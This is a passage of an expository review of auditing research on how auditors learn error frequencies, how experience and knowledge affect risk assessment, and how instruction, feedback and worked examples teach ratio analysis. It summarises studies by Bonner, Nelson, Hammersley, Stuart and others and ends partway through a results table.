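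The benchmark could also be at fault if it came from records of the errors that auditors detected.

### Knowing a frequency without being able to use it

Auditors may also know how common an error is but fail to recall it because of how the question is worded. Nelson and colleagues designed their experiment to test this. They suspected that auditors organise their memories of errors mainly by audit objective, whereas audit plans usually go through one transaction cycle at a time. When asked to sort the nine errors into three groups however they liked, 36 of the 47 auditors produced groups closer to the objectives than to the cycles.

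After the auditors had seen the 49 presentations, the researchers asked some of them questions that started from an objective, such as "Given that an error concerns validity, how likely is it to be in sales?" They asked the others questions that started from a cycle, such as "Given that an error is in sales, how likely is it to concern validity?" Each auditor answered one question whose correct answer was 14.3% and another whose correct answer was 57.1%.

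| Right answer | Average estimate, starting from an objective | Average estimate, starting from a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 14.3% | 40.6% | 48.6% |
| 57.1% | 56.8% | 46.3% |

Auditors who started from an objective could tell the rarer combination from the more common one, although they greatly overestimated how often the rarer one occurred. Those who started from a cycle could not tell them apart, even though both groups had seen errors in the same proportions. The auditors also estimated the overall frequencies of cycles and of objectives equally well, so the difference was not due to a failure to learn one of the two.

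The same thing happened when the auditors planned their time. They divided 100 hours among an "other" category and three categories of error that had appeared in the ratio 1:2:4. Auditors who divided hours between cycles for a given objective allotted 25.3, 31.5 and 37.4 hours to the three, from least to most frequent. Those who divided hours between objectives for a given cycle allotted 33.3, 27.5 and 31.0, which did not follow the frequencies. The second result is more worrying for practice, because audit plans normally require auditors to work within a cycle.

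These findings could help explain why studies of frequency knowledge disagree, since an auditor might do well or badly depending on how the question is worded. Experience might also improve one kind of answer and not the other, because Tubbs found that objectives become more important to auditors over time. But Nelson and colleagues compared forms of question, not levels of experience, so their results do not show that this happened in Ashton's study. They do show that a poor answer about frequencies is weak evidence that the auditor never learned them. A firm could therefore ask its planners about each objective first and then rearrange the answers by cycle.

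### When the common error is the wrong one

Knowing which errors are common can also mislead auditors. Joseph, Heiman-Hoffman and Moser (1995), in *The Impact of an Auditor's Initial Hypothesis on Subsequent Performance*, tested this with almost the same pair of errors as the example above. They showed auditors a pattern of changes in a company's figures in which sales and receivables were too high, and asked each auditor for an initial explanation. They then gave half the auditors further information that fitted a very frequent error, a sales cutoff error, and the other half information that fitted an infrequent one, recording sales twice.

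| Auditor's initial explanation | Performance when the true error was sales cutoff | Performance when the true error was sales recorded twice |
|---|---|---|
| Sales cutoff | Best | Worst |
| A less frequent error | Moderate | Moderate |

The auditors chose their own initial explanations, so those who thought of cutoff may have differed from the rest in other ways. They were probably not just worse auditors, because then they should have done worse on both errors. The information about cutoff was not simply easier to interpret either, because then the other auditors would also have done better when cutoff was the true error. The results fit Joseph and colleagues' prediction that an initial explanation would make it harder to switch to another, especially when the initial explanation was a frequent error.

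Some reluctance to switch is reasonable. Under Bayes' rule, an auditor who starts out 80% sure of early booking needs more evidence to abandon it than one who starts out unsure. Suppose the auditor in the earlier example finds a customer complaint that is ten times as likely under double billing as under early booking. The odds of early booking against double billing fall from 4:1 to 4:10, so the probability of early booking drops from 80% to 29%, and the auditor should favour double billing. If the complaint were only twice as likely under double billing, the odds would be 4:2 and the auditor should stay with early booking. Whether the auditors in the experiment were too stubborn therefore depends on how strongly the new information favoured the rare error.

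Auditors may still do better overall by starting with the common error, even if they then miss more of the rarer ones. Suppose auditors who start with cutoff identify 90% of cutoff errors and 40% of double billings, while those who start with something rarer identify 70% of each. These rates are invented, but they follow the pattern in the experiment. If cutoff is the true error in 80% of cases and double billing in the rest, auditors who start with cutoff are right 80% of the time, compared with 70% for the others. Starting with cutoff does worse only when it accounts for less than 60% of cases.

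That calculation treats all missed errors as equally bad. With the same invented rates, an auditor who starts with cutoff misses 8 cutoff errors in every 100 cases instead of 24, but misses 12 double billings instead of 6. If missing a double billing does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as missing a cutoff error, the auditor would be better off not starting with cutoff, the more common explanation.

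## Which audit tasks experience improves

When managers do better than new staff at an audit task, they may have learned how to do it, or they may be the more able people whom the firm kept and promoted. Bonner pointed out that either explanation could account for the result of a 1979 study by Moriarity, in which experienced auditors predicted bankruptcies better than students did.

Some researchers had tried to separate the two by adding a task unrelated to auditing. In Butt's 1988 experiment, experienced auditors were better than inexperienced ones at judging the relative frequency of financial statement errors, but no better at judging the frequency of vocabulary words. Marchant (1987) found that experienced auditors were better at using analogies to explain an odd figure in the accounts, but not at a general analogies test. So the experienced auditors probably did not just have better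 memories or sharper reasoning. But they might still have been better at every audit task, whatever knowledge it required, so Bonner compared two audit tasks.

### Comparing two gaps

Both tasks are part of planning an audit. Control risk is the risk that a company's controls will fail to prevent or catch a material misstatement. Analytical procedure risk, or analytical risk, is the risk that an analytical procedure will miss a misstatement that the controls let through. If the controls miss 30% of material misstatements and the planned procedure misses half of those, 15% get past both. An auditor who thinks the procedure misses only a fifth will put the figure at 6% and will probably plan too little detailed testing.

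Bonner tested staff with about two years' experience and managers with about six, all from two national firms. Both groups already assessed controls in their work, but only the managers knew analytical risk well. She assigned each person at random to one task. Her prediction concerned the difference between two gaps:

*(managers − staff on analytical risk) − (managers − staff on control risk)*

If managers' greater ability raises their scores by two points on every audit task, it adds two points to both gaps and cancels out when one gap is subtracted from the other. Knowledge that only managers have adds only to the first gap. Statisticians call the resulting difference between the gaps an interaction between experience and task.

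Ability cancels out only if it helps about equally on both tasks. If analytical risk were harder to assess, ability might help more on that task, and the interaction would appear even if managers had no extra knowledge. Bonner guarded against this by choosing tasks with a similar structure. In both, the auditor selects the relevant cues, measures them and combines them into a rating such as low, medium or high. That makes ability a less likely explanation, though similar structure does not guarantee equal difficulty.

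### Recognising the relevant cues

In the first experiment, 38 staff and 28 managers read a short description of a small manufacturer called Southern Mills. They then circled "yes" or "no" to mark whether each of 16 cues was relevant to the risk they had to assess. Eight of the cues were relevant.

| Task | A relevant cue | An irrelevant cue |
|---|---|---|
| Control risk | Whether someone independently accounts for the serial order of bills | Whether sales are seasonal |
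| Analytical risk | How many independent sources of data the auditor uses to form an expectation | How the auditor projects errors in a sample to the whole population |

Bonner chose irrelevant cues that would look plausible. For example, seasonal sales may affect how likely a misstatement is to occur, but not whether the controls will catch it. Projecting errors from a sample matters when an auditor tests individual invoices, but an analytical procedure does not use a sample in that way. Each person's score was the number of relevant cues they accepted minus the number of irrelevant cues they accepted. The maximum was eight, and anyone who circled "yes" for every cue would get zero.

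Managers did not do significantly better than staff on control risk at either firm. On analytical risk, managers did significantly better than staff at the second firm but not at the first. Staff at the two firms did not differ significantly on this task, so the difference between the firms seems to develop later in people's careers.

Bonner looked for an explanation in the firms' audit manuals. The second firm had a form for assessing analytical risk, with extensive instructions that identified the relevant cues. The first had no such form and less extensive instructions. Managers seem to have learned the relevant cues from four or five more years of work only at the firm whose instructions identified them.

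This explanation is plausible but not well tested, because with only two firms, some other difference between them could be responsible. Bonner found the predicted interaction at the second firm among just 29 people in four groups. Her p-value of 0.047 matches a one-sided test, which is defensible because she had predicted the direction, but a two-sided test would give about 0.09. In her abstract, she reports that experience helped auditors select cues for analytical risk, but she does not mention that it did so at only one firm.

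The two firms' managers recognised the relevant cues equally well, but the first firm's managers accepted many more irrelevant ones. For example, a manager might wrongly think an analytical procedure is safer because the team plans a large sample for a different test. Two later studies also suggest that experience helps auditors ignore irrelevant information. Tirta and Sholihin report that experienced auditors in a 1996 study by Davis were more selective in choosing relevant information. In a 1999 study by Shelton, irrelevant information did not influence more experienced auditors when they judged whether a company could stay in business.

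Bonner's test was easier than real work in that participants had to recognise relevant cues on a list rather than think of them unprompted. But it was also harder, because she did not let them use reference materials. Staff at the second firm could normally have opened the manual and read the form, and might then have done nearly as well as their managers.

Bonner took the cues that counted as right answers from professional guidance, and experienced auditors checked them in pilot tests. A high score therefore partly measures agreement with that guidance, so auditors at a firm whose manual resembled it would have an advantage.

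### Weighing the cues

The second experiment tested what auditors do once they have the right cues. Bonner gave 16 short cases, each with five relevant cues, to 41 staff and 23 managers who had not been in the first experiment. Every cue was either high or low, and the auditors rated the risk in each case on a nine-point scale.

In one of the analytical risk cases, the auditor bases the expectation on independent, detailed data and a sophisticated method, but the team plans to do little to check that the data are reliable or to investigate any differences it finds. An auditor will think this procedure is fairly safe if they care most about independent data, but not if they care most about following up differences.

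Nobody knows the correct weights for these cues, so Bonner measured how far auditors agreed on them. She ran a linear regression on each auditor's 16 ratings to estimate how far each cue moved that auditor's rating. The regression also gives a predicted rating for every case. The correlation between two auditors' predicted ratings is called the matching index, *G*. Because the cues in her cases varied independently of one another, *G* depends only on the two sets of weights. If one auditor's weights are *a*₁ to *a*₅ and the other's are *b*₁ to *b*₅, then:

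*G = (a₁b₁ + … + a₅b₅) / √[(a₁² + … + a₅²)(b₁² + … + b₅²)]*

Suppose one auditor's rating moves by two points for independent data and one point for detailed data, a second auditor's moves by one point for independent data and two for detailed data, and both ignore everything else. Their matching index is 0.80. A third auditor who considers only how the team will investigate differences would have an index of zero with each of them.

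| Average matching index | Control risk | Analytical risk |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 0.468 | 0.201 |
| Managers | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| *Gap* | *0.267* | *0.542* |

Managers agreed with one another about equally well on both tasks. Staff agreed much less, especially on analytical risk, where the gap between managers and staff was twice as large as on the other task, as Bonner had predicted. This time the two firms showed the same pattern. Bonner had expected this because the firms' managers had earlier differed only on irrelevant cues, and this experiment contained none.

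The gap on control risk is also large, although Bonner had assumed that more experience would not significantly affect staff's performance on it. Auditors may learn in their first two years which controls matter, but take longer to learn how much each one matters.

Bonner put the probability of getting so large an interaction by chance at 0.010, but the interaction is less certain than that figure implies, because her calculation treats 521 pairs of auditors as separate observations when there were only 64 people. One staff auditor with odd views lowers the index in every pair that includes them. The difference on analytical risk is still so large that it is unlikely to be an accident.

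Staff might have disagreed because they were careless or tired and rated similar cases differently. To check this, Bonner used a standard formula from psychology, the lens model, which splits the agreement between two people's actual ratings into parts:

*rₐ = G·R₁·R₂ + C·√(1 − R₁²)·√(1 − R₂²)*

Here *rₐ* is the correlation between the two sets of ratings, *R* measures how consistently each auditor follows their own weights, and *C* is the agreement the regressions don't capture. On analytical risk, *R* averaged 0.874 for staff and 0.928 for managers, and experience had no significant effect on it. Each staff auditor therefore followed a fairly stable rule, but the rules differed from person to person. These differences were the main reason staff's actual ratings of analytical risk had an average correlation of only 0.171, compared with 0.634 for managers.

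All these figures measure agreement, not accuracy. The index also ignores how high the ratings are overall. An auditor who always rates risk two points higher than a colleague can still score perfect agreement with that colleague, although the two would plan different amounts of testing. Bonner defends her measure by citing Ashton (1985), who found that agreement and accuracy were highly correlated in two accounting studies. This gives the measure some support, but her own experiment has no right answers to check it against.

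Bonner also asked auditors to rank the eight relevant cues from the first experiment by importance. Managers and staff did not differ in how much they agreed on these rankings for either task. She attributes this to people's inability to report the weights they actually use. A firm that quizzed its staff on the importance of each cue might therefore conclude that they were ready to assess analytical risk, when practice cases would show that they were not.

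### Measuring ability as well

Bonner and Lewis found that knowledge and ability were a better guide to auditors' performance than years of experience. Their study directly measured factors that the two-task design could only cancel out. According to Tirta and Sholihin, the study tested problem-solving ability and three kinds of knowledge: general knowledge of accounting and auditing, general knowledge of business, and subspecialty knowledge, which only some auditors acquire, such as how to audit a bank.

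Experienced auditors can do better on average even when experience is a poor guide to how well an individual will do. Suppose experienced auditors average 70 on a test, an equal number of inexperienced ones average 60, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 12. Experience then accounts for about 15% of the variance in scores (25 out of 169), and the other 85% is variation between people with the same experience. A firm that assigned work by rank would often give a task to someone worse at it than a junior colleague.

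The comparison somewhat favours knowledge and ability, because several measures together nearly always fit the data better than one unless researchers correct for the number of measures. A knowledge test may also resemble the task it is meant to predict. Still, other researchers quickly took up the idea of treating knowledge as the link between experience and performance. In his published discussion of the paper, Garry Marchant suggested treating performance as an output and identifying the inputs and how they are related, much as Libby and Luft did three years later.

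*A Model of the Effects of Audit Task Complexity* (Bonner, 1994) reviews research suggesting that skill, meaning both knowledge and ability, makes more difference as tasks become more complex. In Bonner's model, a task is more complex when there is more information or when the information is less clear, such as when nobody has told the auditor what the cues are. Some psychologists think experts have their greatest advantage when information is unclear.

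This is a possible alternative explanation for the 1990 results. If staff found analytical risk less clear than control risk, abler auditors might have gained more on it. But this does not easily explain the first experiment, in which managers at both firms did similarly on control risk but only one firm's managers beat their staff on analytical risk. Ability would explain this only if that firm's managers were abler in some way that did not show in their assessments of controls. Bonner's 1994 paper also reanalysed earlier studies of ratio analysis and of judging whether a company can stay in business. Performance fell as complexity rose relative to skill, but in ratio analysis this was due to skill alone.

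More knowledge can also lead auditors into a different kind of mistake. Frederick and Libby (1986), whose study Bonner describes, told auditors about a weakness in a company's controls and asked how likely certain errors were. Experienced auditors rated two errors occurring together as more likely than either error on its own. This is impossible, because each error occurs whenever both do. Inexperienced auditors rated the pair above only one of the two errors. The experienced auditors knew which errors a given weakness tends to cause, so the pair seemed more plausible to them. They may also have taken "sales are overstated" to mean that only sales were overstated, in which case their answers were reasonable.

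### Specialists who see part of a pattern

Auditors who specialize in one industry learn about it through training and work. According to *Auditor performance variation* (2008), earlier research established that this knowledge lets them outperform non-specialists on a range of industry-specific tasks.

Hammersley (2006), in *Pattern Identification and Industry-Specialist Auditors*, tested whether such knowledge helps when some of the evidence is missing. Some misstatements leave several cues that suggest a problem only when considered together. Suppose the appliance maker gives one distributor six months to pay, rents extra warehouse space in December and receives a large batch of returns in January. Together, these facts may mean that the company recorded sales of goods the distributor never really agreed to keep. On a large audit, three different people might each come across one of them.

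Hammersley seeded a misstatement in a case and gave auditors either a full or a partial pattern of cues. All the auditors were industry specialists, some working on a case from their own industry and others not, so general ability is unlikely to explain any difference between the two groups.

Specialists working in their own industry could fill in a partial pattern. They formed a more complete idea of what might be wrong, which Hammersley calls a problem representation (a mental model in her 2003 thesis of the same title). They rated the risk of misstatement higher and suggested procedures that would efficiently test for the seeded misstatement. Specialists working outside their industry did not recognise what the pattern implied, even when they were given all of it.

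The outsiders also rated the risk of misstatement higher when they saw a partial pattern, but the procedures they suggested were not aimed at the seeded misstatement. Auditors can respond to a general worry by doing more of every test and still miss the problem. In the appliance example, they might double the sample of invoices and find that every one matched a shipping document, because the goods did leave the warehouse. An auditor who suspected a hidden right of return would read the distributor's contract instead.

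An auditor who fills in missing cues may see a pattern in facts that are harmless. The mistake need not matter much if the auditor then runs a test that can distinguish a real pattern from harmless facts. Hammersley found that specialists working in their own industry suggested such tests.

### Looking for the effect in company records

Experiments test auditors on short cases with no client to talk to. To find out whether knowledge improves real audits, researchers use archival data (published accounts and other existing records). Goldman, Harris and Omer used income tax accounts to study whether task-specific knowledge improves audit quality. Tax suits this question because it is complicated, and an auditor can know a great deal about sales or inventory without knowing the tax rules.

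Archival researchers cannot give auditors a test or plant an error, so they need a stand-in for audit quality. One stand-in is whether the company later has to correct its accounts. For tax, that would mean a later correction to its tax expense or to what it owes the tax authorities. But a poor audit will count as a good one if nobody discovers the misstatement.

Companies also choose their auditors. Those with complicated tax affairs may look for auditors who know tax well, and they probably have more tax errors before the audit. Knowledgeable auditors could then appear no better than others even if they found a far larger share of the errors. Alternatively, well-run companies may be more willing to pay for specialists, who would then get credit for accounts that were already in good order.

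Minutti-Meza (2010) tried to remove this problem in *Does Auditor Industry Specialization Improve Audit Quality?* by matching clients of specialist auditors with clients of non-specialists in the same industry and of similar size and performance. He found no significant differences in audit quality between the two groups. At least some of the apparent advantage of specialists in other studies may therefore come from their clients.

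This does not contradict Hammersley, partly because archival studies measure expertise crudely. They usually classify a whole firm or office as a specialist based on its clients, which does not show what the people on a particular audit know. The classification also depends on the measure used. A firm that audits half the airlines in a country is a specialist by market share, even if airlines bring in only 2% of its fees. Audousset-Coulier, Jeny and Jiang (2016), in *The validity of auditor industry specialization measures*, compared 30 such measures and found that they classified auditors inconsistently.

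Misclassifying auditors can hide a real difference between specialists and others. Suppose material misstatements remain in 6% of the accounts that true specialists audit and 10% of those that others audit. If 30% of the auditors in each labeled group belong in the other, the measured rates become 7.2% and 8.8%, and the gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 1.6. Researchers would need about six times as many audits to detect the smaller gap with the same confidence.

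## Learning to diagnose errors with and without feedback

Comparing managers with new staff can show that managers know more, but not which part of their experience they learned it from. Bonner and Walker (1994) studied learning more directly in *The Effects of Instruction and Experience on the Acquisition of Auditing Knowledge*. They taught American students ratio analysis, the skill of working out which error could explain a set of unexpected ratios. They varied the instruction, practice and feedback, and measured which students learned.

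*The Impact of Immediate Feedback on Student Performance* (Stuart, 2004) quotes a 1991 review by Bonner and Pennington, who found that experts do best on tasks in which they received a fair amount of early instruction, usually before first performing them. But those experts had also practised the tasks for years, so the review could not show whether instruction alone would have been enough.

### Reading a pattern of ratios

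Bonner and Walker set four ratios to values typical of a manufacturer. The current ratio (current assets divided by current liabilities) was 2.5, inventory turnover (cost of sales divided by inventory) was 4.4, receivables turnover (sales divided by what customers owe) was 5.5, and gross margin was 40%. Each problem then showed some of these ratios as higher or lower than expected.

Stuart borrowed these values for an experiment in Singapore. In one of her problems, the current ratio was too high, receivables turnover was too low and the other two ratios were unchanged. Students had to choose among four errors. The table shows how each error would affect the ratios if the company takes goods out of its inventory records as soon as it records a sale.

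| Error | Current ratio | Inventory turnover | Receivables turnover | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company bills for too many items, but its inventory records are right | Up | Same | Down | Up |
| The company records a sale and its cost before shipping the goods | Up | Up | Down | Same |
| The company fails to write off debts that customers will never pay | Up | Same | Down | Same |
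| The company records payments to suppliers twice | Up | Same | Same | Same |

The answer is the unpaid debts. All four errors raise the current ratio, so that ratio doesn't help tell them apart. Each wrong answer fits three of the four ratios, so a student who settles for an explanation that fits most of the evidence will often be wrong.

### Two kinds of rule and two kinds of feedback

Bonner and Walker distinguished how-to rules from understanding rules. How-to rules give the steps, such as dividing sales by year-end receivables, comparing the result with the expected figure, and looking for an error that could explain a large difference.

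Understanding rules explain why an error moves a ratio. Take the payments recorded twice. The extra entry removes the same amount from cash and from what the company owes its suppliers. If current assets are $2.5 million and current liabilities $1.0 million, recording a $0.2 million payment a second time leaves $2.3 million and $0.8 million, so the ratio rises from 2.5 to about 2.9 even though the books now show less cash. In general, for current assets *A*, current liabilities *L* and a duplicated payment *x* smaller than either:

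*(A − x)/(L − x) > A/L whenever A > L*

If the company's current liabilities exceeded its current assets, the same error would lower the current ratio. Someone who had only memorised that duplicated payments raise the ratio would predict the wrong effect for that company.

The feedback also came in two kinds. Outcome feedback gives only the right answer, which for the problem in the table is the unpaid debts. Explanatory feedback adds the reason. In Stuart's version, the instructor explained that failing to write off the debts leaves receivables too high but does not affect sales, cost of sales or inventory, so only the current ratio and receivables turnover change.

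### Which combinations taught the skill

| Instruction | No practice | Practice, no feedback | Practice, outcome feedback | Practice, explanatory feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How-to rules | No gain | No gain | No gain | Gain |
| Understanding rules | No gain | No gain | Gain | Gain |

Bonner and Walker found that instruction alone produced no measurable knowledge, even when it included understanding rules, which explain why errors change ratios. Adding practice without feedback did not help, perhaps because students who choose the wrong error and never find out have no reason to change their approach. Practice with explanatory feedback produced knowledge after any form of instruction, but practice with outcome feedback did so only for students who had first been taught the understanding rules.

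One plausible reason is that those students could supply the missing explanation themselves. Once they knew that the answer was the unpaid debts, they could work out how that error affects each ratio and see where their own choice had failed. Students with only how-to rules could remember which error went with that pattern, but this would help little with the next problem, because each of the four ratios can rise, fall or stay the same, giving 81 possible patterns.

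Abler students learned more, and knowledge was related to performance in ratio analysis, as Libby and Luft's model would predict.

In firms, explanatory feedback takes more time and needs more experienced staff, and Bonner and Walker warned that it may be inaccurate or unavailable under time pressure. They suggested that teaching understanding rules and then giving outcome feedback could be an adequate and cheaper substitute. But they also noted that universities and firms mostly taught only how-to rules for ratio analysis. A trainee taught this way who then received only outcome feedback would have been in one of the conditions where students gained nothing.

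### A test in Singapore

Stuart tested part of this on 85 second-year accounting students at a large university in Singapore. They were used to lectures of 450 or more people, with no quizzes or marked homework, so immediate feedback was new to them. She randomly assigned 27 students to take a test with no preparation. The other 58 first had an hour of training, which included five multiple-choice problems like the one above. Half of the trained students received explanatory feedback immediately after each problem, and the other half received none.

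The test lasted 30 minutes and used different errors from the training. It began with two more multiple-choice problems. The students then compared a company's draft statements with the auditor's projections, looking for three seeded errors. Finally, they had to explain a set of unexpected ratios without a list of possible answers and write the accounting entry that would correct the error.

| Average score (maximum) | No training | Training and practice, no feedback | Training and practice, explanatory feedback |
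|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (4) | 2.21 | 2.14 | 2.74 |
| Comparison with projections (4) | 1.79 | 1.52 | 2.17 |
| Unaided explanation of ratios (4) | 1.07 | 0.74 | 1.54 |
| *Total (12)* | *5.07* | *4.40* | *6.45* |

Students who received feedback scored about two points more in total than those who practised without it (p = 0.0007), and 1.4 points more than those who had no training (p = 0.014). Students who practised without feedback scored lower than those with no training, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Stuart suggests that repeating problems they could not solve may have frustrated them.

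The groups' multiple-choice scores did not differ significantly, even though those questions were the most like the training. Stuart had expected this result because Singaporean students already did well on such questions. But the feedback group led the practice-only group by almost as much on these questions as on the comparison task, and a test with only two questions, each marked all or nothing, could easily have missed a real effect.

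The experiment also had each group sit in its own room, so any other difference between the rooms, such as a livelier discussion, would look like an effect of the feedback. The gains were modest too. Even after feedback, students averaged 1.54 out of 4 when they had to explain the ratios unaided, and the best student with no training scored the same as the best student with feedback. Still, the results agree with Bonner and Walker's finding that practice at diagnosis needs feedback. Stuart did not test outcome feedback, so the results don't show when it is enough.

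### Asking learners to explain

Understanding rules may work because they let students explain the answers to themselves. If so, asking trainees for an explanation might also help. *Knowledge Acquisition in Auditing* (Earley, 2001) tested this with novice auditors learning to judge property valuations.

The value of a commercial building depends heavily on the discount rate, which converts future rent into a value today. For a steady rent that never ends, the value is the yearly rent divided by the rate. A building that earns $1 million a year is worth $12.5 million at 8% but $10 million at 10%, so a company that wants to show a higher value has a reason to propose a low rate. To judge whether the rate is reasonable, an auditor has to consider several cues together. For instance, a tenant's financial trouble matters more if the valuation includes ten more years of that tenant's rent than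 if the lease is about to end.

Earley compared two inexpensive forms of training for auditors. One gave them explanatory feedback, and the other, called self-explanation, had them explain for themselves why a rate was or was not reasonable. Each improved the auditors' procedural knowledge, meaning their ability to apply what they knew to the task, and the two together helped more than either alone. The benefit of self-explanation depended mainly on how well the auditors reasoned, so a firm cannot expect much from it when trainees write poor explanations.

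A second experiment, *A Note on The Use of Self-explanation as a Training Tool* (Earley, 2003), varied whether auditors received the right answer before or after explaining. Those who had to explain without it reasoned less well and so performed worse. This makes sense because an auditor who has misjudged a rate may build a careful argument for the wrong conclusion, while one who already knows the rate is too low can focus on finding out why.

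Together with Bonner and Walker's results, this suggests that the right answer helps learners who can, and do, work out the reasons for it. A supervisor with no time to explain a correction could at least give the answer and ask the junior auditor to explain why it is right.

### Learning from worked examples

In all these methods, the learner attempts problems. A worked example instead presents a problem with its solution. The Singapore problem would become a worked example if the instructor handed out the table of errors and ratios with the answer marked and an explanation of why each of the other three errors does not fit.

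Dillard-Eggers and Roberts (2010), in *An efficient method for acquiring auditing procedural knowledge*, used worked examples to teach people to identify why ratios differed from expectations. Studying the examples was enough to improve the learners' procedural knowledge, but the effect depended on how much declarative knowledge (relevant facts and definitions) they already had.

This contradicts the view that auditors need practice and feedback to learn diagnosis, but it is easier to reconcile with Bonner and Walker's actual results, in which students learned nothing measurable from rules alone. A worked example applies rules to a particular case and shows the right answer, much as explanatory feedback does, except that the learner has not tried the problem first. Novices may learn diagnosis by connecting reasons to cases, with practice being only one way to get them to do so.

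Worked examples would be cheaper than practice with feedback, since a firm could write them once and give them to every new recruit. However, trainees cannot tell from reading a solution whether they could have found it themselves, so the firm would still need to test them.

### Practice at judging, with no accounts to produce

The learners in these experiments got better at diagnosing errors by practicing diagnosis or by reading how someone else had done it. None of them kept a company's books as part of the experiments, so at least one skill in judging accounts can improve without further practice at producing them.

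Producing accounts may still have taught them something. Stuart's students had already taken accounting classes, and her test required them to write a correcting entry, which is a small bookkeeping task. An understanding rule is also knowledge of how accounts are made. To see why a duplicated payment raises the current ratio, a person must know which two balances the entry changes. To find out whether people need to have made such entries themselves, researchers would have to give the same training to learners with and without bookkeeping experience.

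*The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality and Development* (Carrasco, 2016) reports a related experiment on whether auditors get better at reviewing tests by first carrying them out. The analysis covered 67 master's students in accounting. About half tested a fictional company's investments, while the rest reviewed the same tests, supposedly done by a first-year auditor. Everyone then reviewed a second company's workpapers, which contained eight seeded errors. Five were mechanical, such as a correction with its debit and credit reversed, and three were conceptual, such as putting an investment in the wrong category.

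People who had done the tests found 1.06 errors on average and those who had reviewed them found 0.94, which is not a significant difference. Carrasco concluded that doing the tests helped people find mechanical errors, but this was true only when a woman playing an audit manager sat in the room.

| Mechanical errors found, out of five | Working alone | "Manager" in the room |
|---|---|---|
| First carried out the tests | 0.26 | 1.14 |
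| First reviewed the tests | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The figure of 1.14 comes from only 14 people. More importantly, the first task was poor practice for finding errors because it contained none. Carrasco gave everyone three questions with the correct answers afterwards, but one was only there to keep people to time and the other two were about types of investment. Both groups then missed about seven of the eight errors, which is unsurprising given what Bonner and Walker found. The experiment is weak evidence that carrying out tests makes people better reviewers, and too weak to show that it doesn't.

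### How far the results carry over to audits

Bonner and Walker, Stuart and Carrasco all used students. That is reasonable for studying how beginners learn, because experienced auditors would already have picked up some of the skill at work. But it doesn't show whether the same training would help auditors who have spent years using how-to rules and may have to unlearn some habits.

The ratio problems were also much tidier than real ones. A single error always explained all the changes in the ratios, and the expected values were always right. Stuart also took the size of the changes from Bonner and Walker. Whenever an error affected the gross margin, the margin rose or fell by 20 percentage points, and the other three ratios always moved by 0.6. For excess billing alone to lift a margin from 40% to 60%, a company would have to overstate its sales by half. Receivables turnover would then drop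 from 5.5 to 2.2, but the problem would show 4.9. So the students were learning to read the direction of each change and could not use its size. In a real audit the changes are usually smaller, and some have ordinary business causes, such as a price rise.

Timing is also a problem, because Stuart's students received feedback as soon as they had answered, whereas auditors often learn late or never how a judgment turned out. She also tested them straight after the training, but an audit firm that trains its recruits in the summer may not need them to diagnose an unusual ratio until the winter. Outside auditing, Ryan and Koppenhofer (2022) found in an experiment with 199 college students learning basic statistics that prompting students to explain the material to themselves worked better at first than their usual study methods, but did not improve what they retained a semester later.

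## Learning error categories before seeing errors

In Bonner and Walker's experiment, students could learn from the right answer alone only if they already understood why errors change ratios. Knowing error categories may similarly prepare people to learn from experience. Suppose an auditor discovers in March that one company billed a customer twice, and in November that another recorded an investment that did not exist. An auditor who recognises both as validity errors, entries that should not be in the books, can count them together, while a beginner may remember only two unrelated incidents.

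### How beginners group errors

Frederick and colleagues (1994), in *The Structure of Auditors' Knowledge of Financial Statement Errors*, asked managers (with a median of five years' experience), staff auditors (one year) and auditing students to sort cards describing 35 errors by transaction cycle and by audit objective. Managers sorted the errors by meaning. Staff grouped them almost as managers did by cycle, but differently by objective. Students could not sort by meaning on either basis and grouped errors with similar wording. Sorting by wording might pair "next period's sales were included in the current year's revenue" with "fictitious investments were included in the account balance", although the two errors share neither a cycle nor an objective.

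Staff may lag on objectives because they have planned few audit tests, which auditors organise by objective. Their error groups followed the auditing standards and textbooks more closely, while the managers' groups had refinements that seemed to come from planning and testing. Standards, textbooks and training materials were also part of the problem. Frederick and colleagues found that the categories in them were incomplete and inconsistent, so a recruit could learn one set at university and another at the firm.

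New auditors do not quickly learn error categories from their early work. Bonner and colleagues point out that they mostly practise testing controls and balances, from which they learn only indirectly how errors are related. Reviewers comment on their work, but the comments may come late and may not say which category an error belongs to.

This matters because auditors who learn the categories in year three may be unable to count the errors of years one and two by category from memory. Some psychological research suggests that people need to know a category before they can keep track of how often they meet it. Bonner and colleagues describe a 1986 study by Barsalou and Ross, who distinguished natural categories, such as birds and fruit, from categories based on a property, such as round things and red things. Without any preparation, people could tell which natural categories had come up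 more often, but they could do this for properties only if the researchers had taught them beforehand to group things that way.

Audit errors are harder to look for by category than red objects are by color, because a student must first learn what a category such as "cutoff error" means. Bonner and colleagues therefore tested whether a lesson could teach the categories from scratch well enough to change what people learned from the errors they saw next.

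### Teaching the categories first

Their 65 participants were undergraduate and MBA students who knew enough accounting to understand the errors but had not studied cycles or objectives. The researchers randomly assigned each student to learn one of the two groupings. The lesson defined the three categories and explained why each of nine errors belonged in its category. Students then answered 18 multiple-choice questions with explanatory feedback, repeating the set, up to four times, until they got no more than one wrong. Finally, they had to recall the errors in each category and the category of each error.

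The whole session took 33 minutes on average. Before the lesson, the students' groupings correlated with the correct grouping at an average of 0.31 for cycles and 0.37 for objectives. Afterwards, every student sorted all nine errors correctly, and all but one did so again when they returned one or two days later.

At this second session, as in the 1995 experiment by Nelson and colleagues, the students saw the nine errors in 49 short presentations, with no mention of frequencies. The grid below shows one version of the counts. The computer randomly assigned cycles to columns and objectives to rows for each student, so students could not do well by guessing that, say, sales errors are common in real life.

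| | Sales | Inventory | Investments | *Total* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | Sales booked early: 1 | Delivery dated too late: 2 | Treasury bills in the wrong year: 4 | *7* |
| Validity | Customers billed twice: 2 | Too many finished goods: 4 | Fictitious investments: 8 | *14* |
| Valuation | Bad debts set too low: 4 | Obsolete stock at old value: 8 | Securities not written down: 16 | *28* |
| *Total* | *7* | *14* | *28* | *49* |

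Students then used a slider from 1 to 34 to estimate how many errors they had seen in each cycle and each objective. Because every student estimated all six totals, the researchers could compare each student's estimates for the three categories they had learned with their estimates for the other three. Differences in ability or attention between students cannot explain a gap between the two sets of estimates.

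After these questions and a planning task, the researchers showed everyone a list of the errors in each category, with the reasons, and asked for the six totals again.

| Times the category appeared | Learned beforehand | Not learned | Learned beforehand, after seeing the list | Not learned, after seeing the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 | 14.1 |
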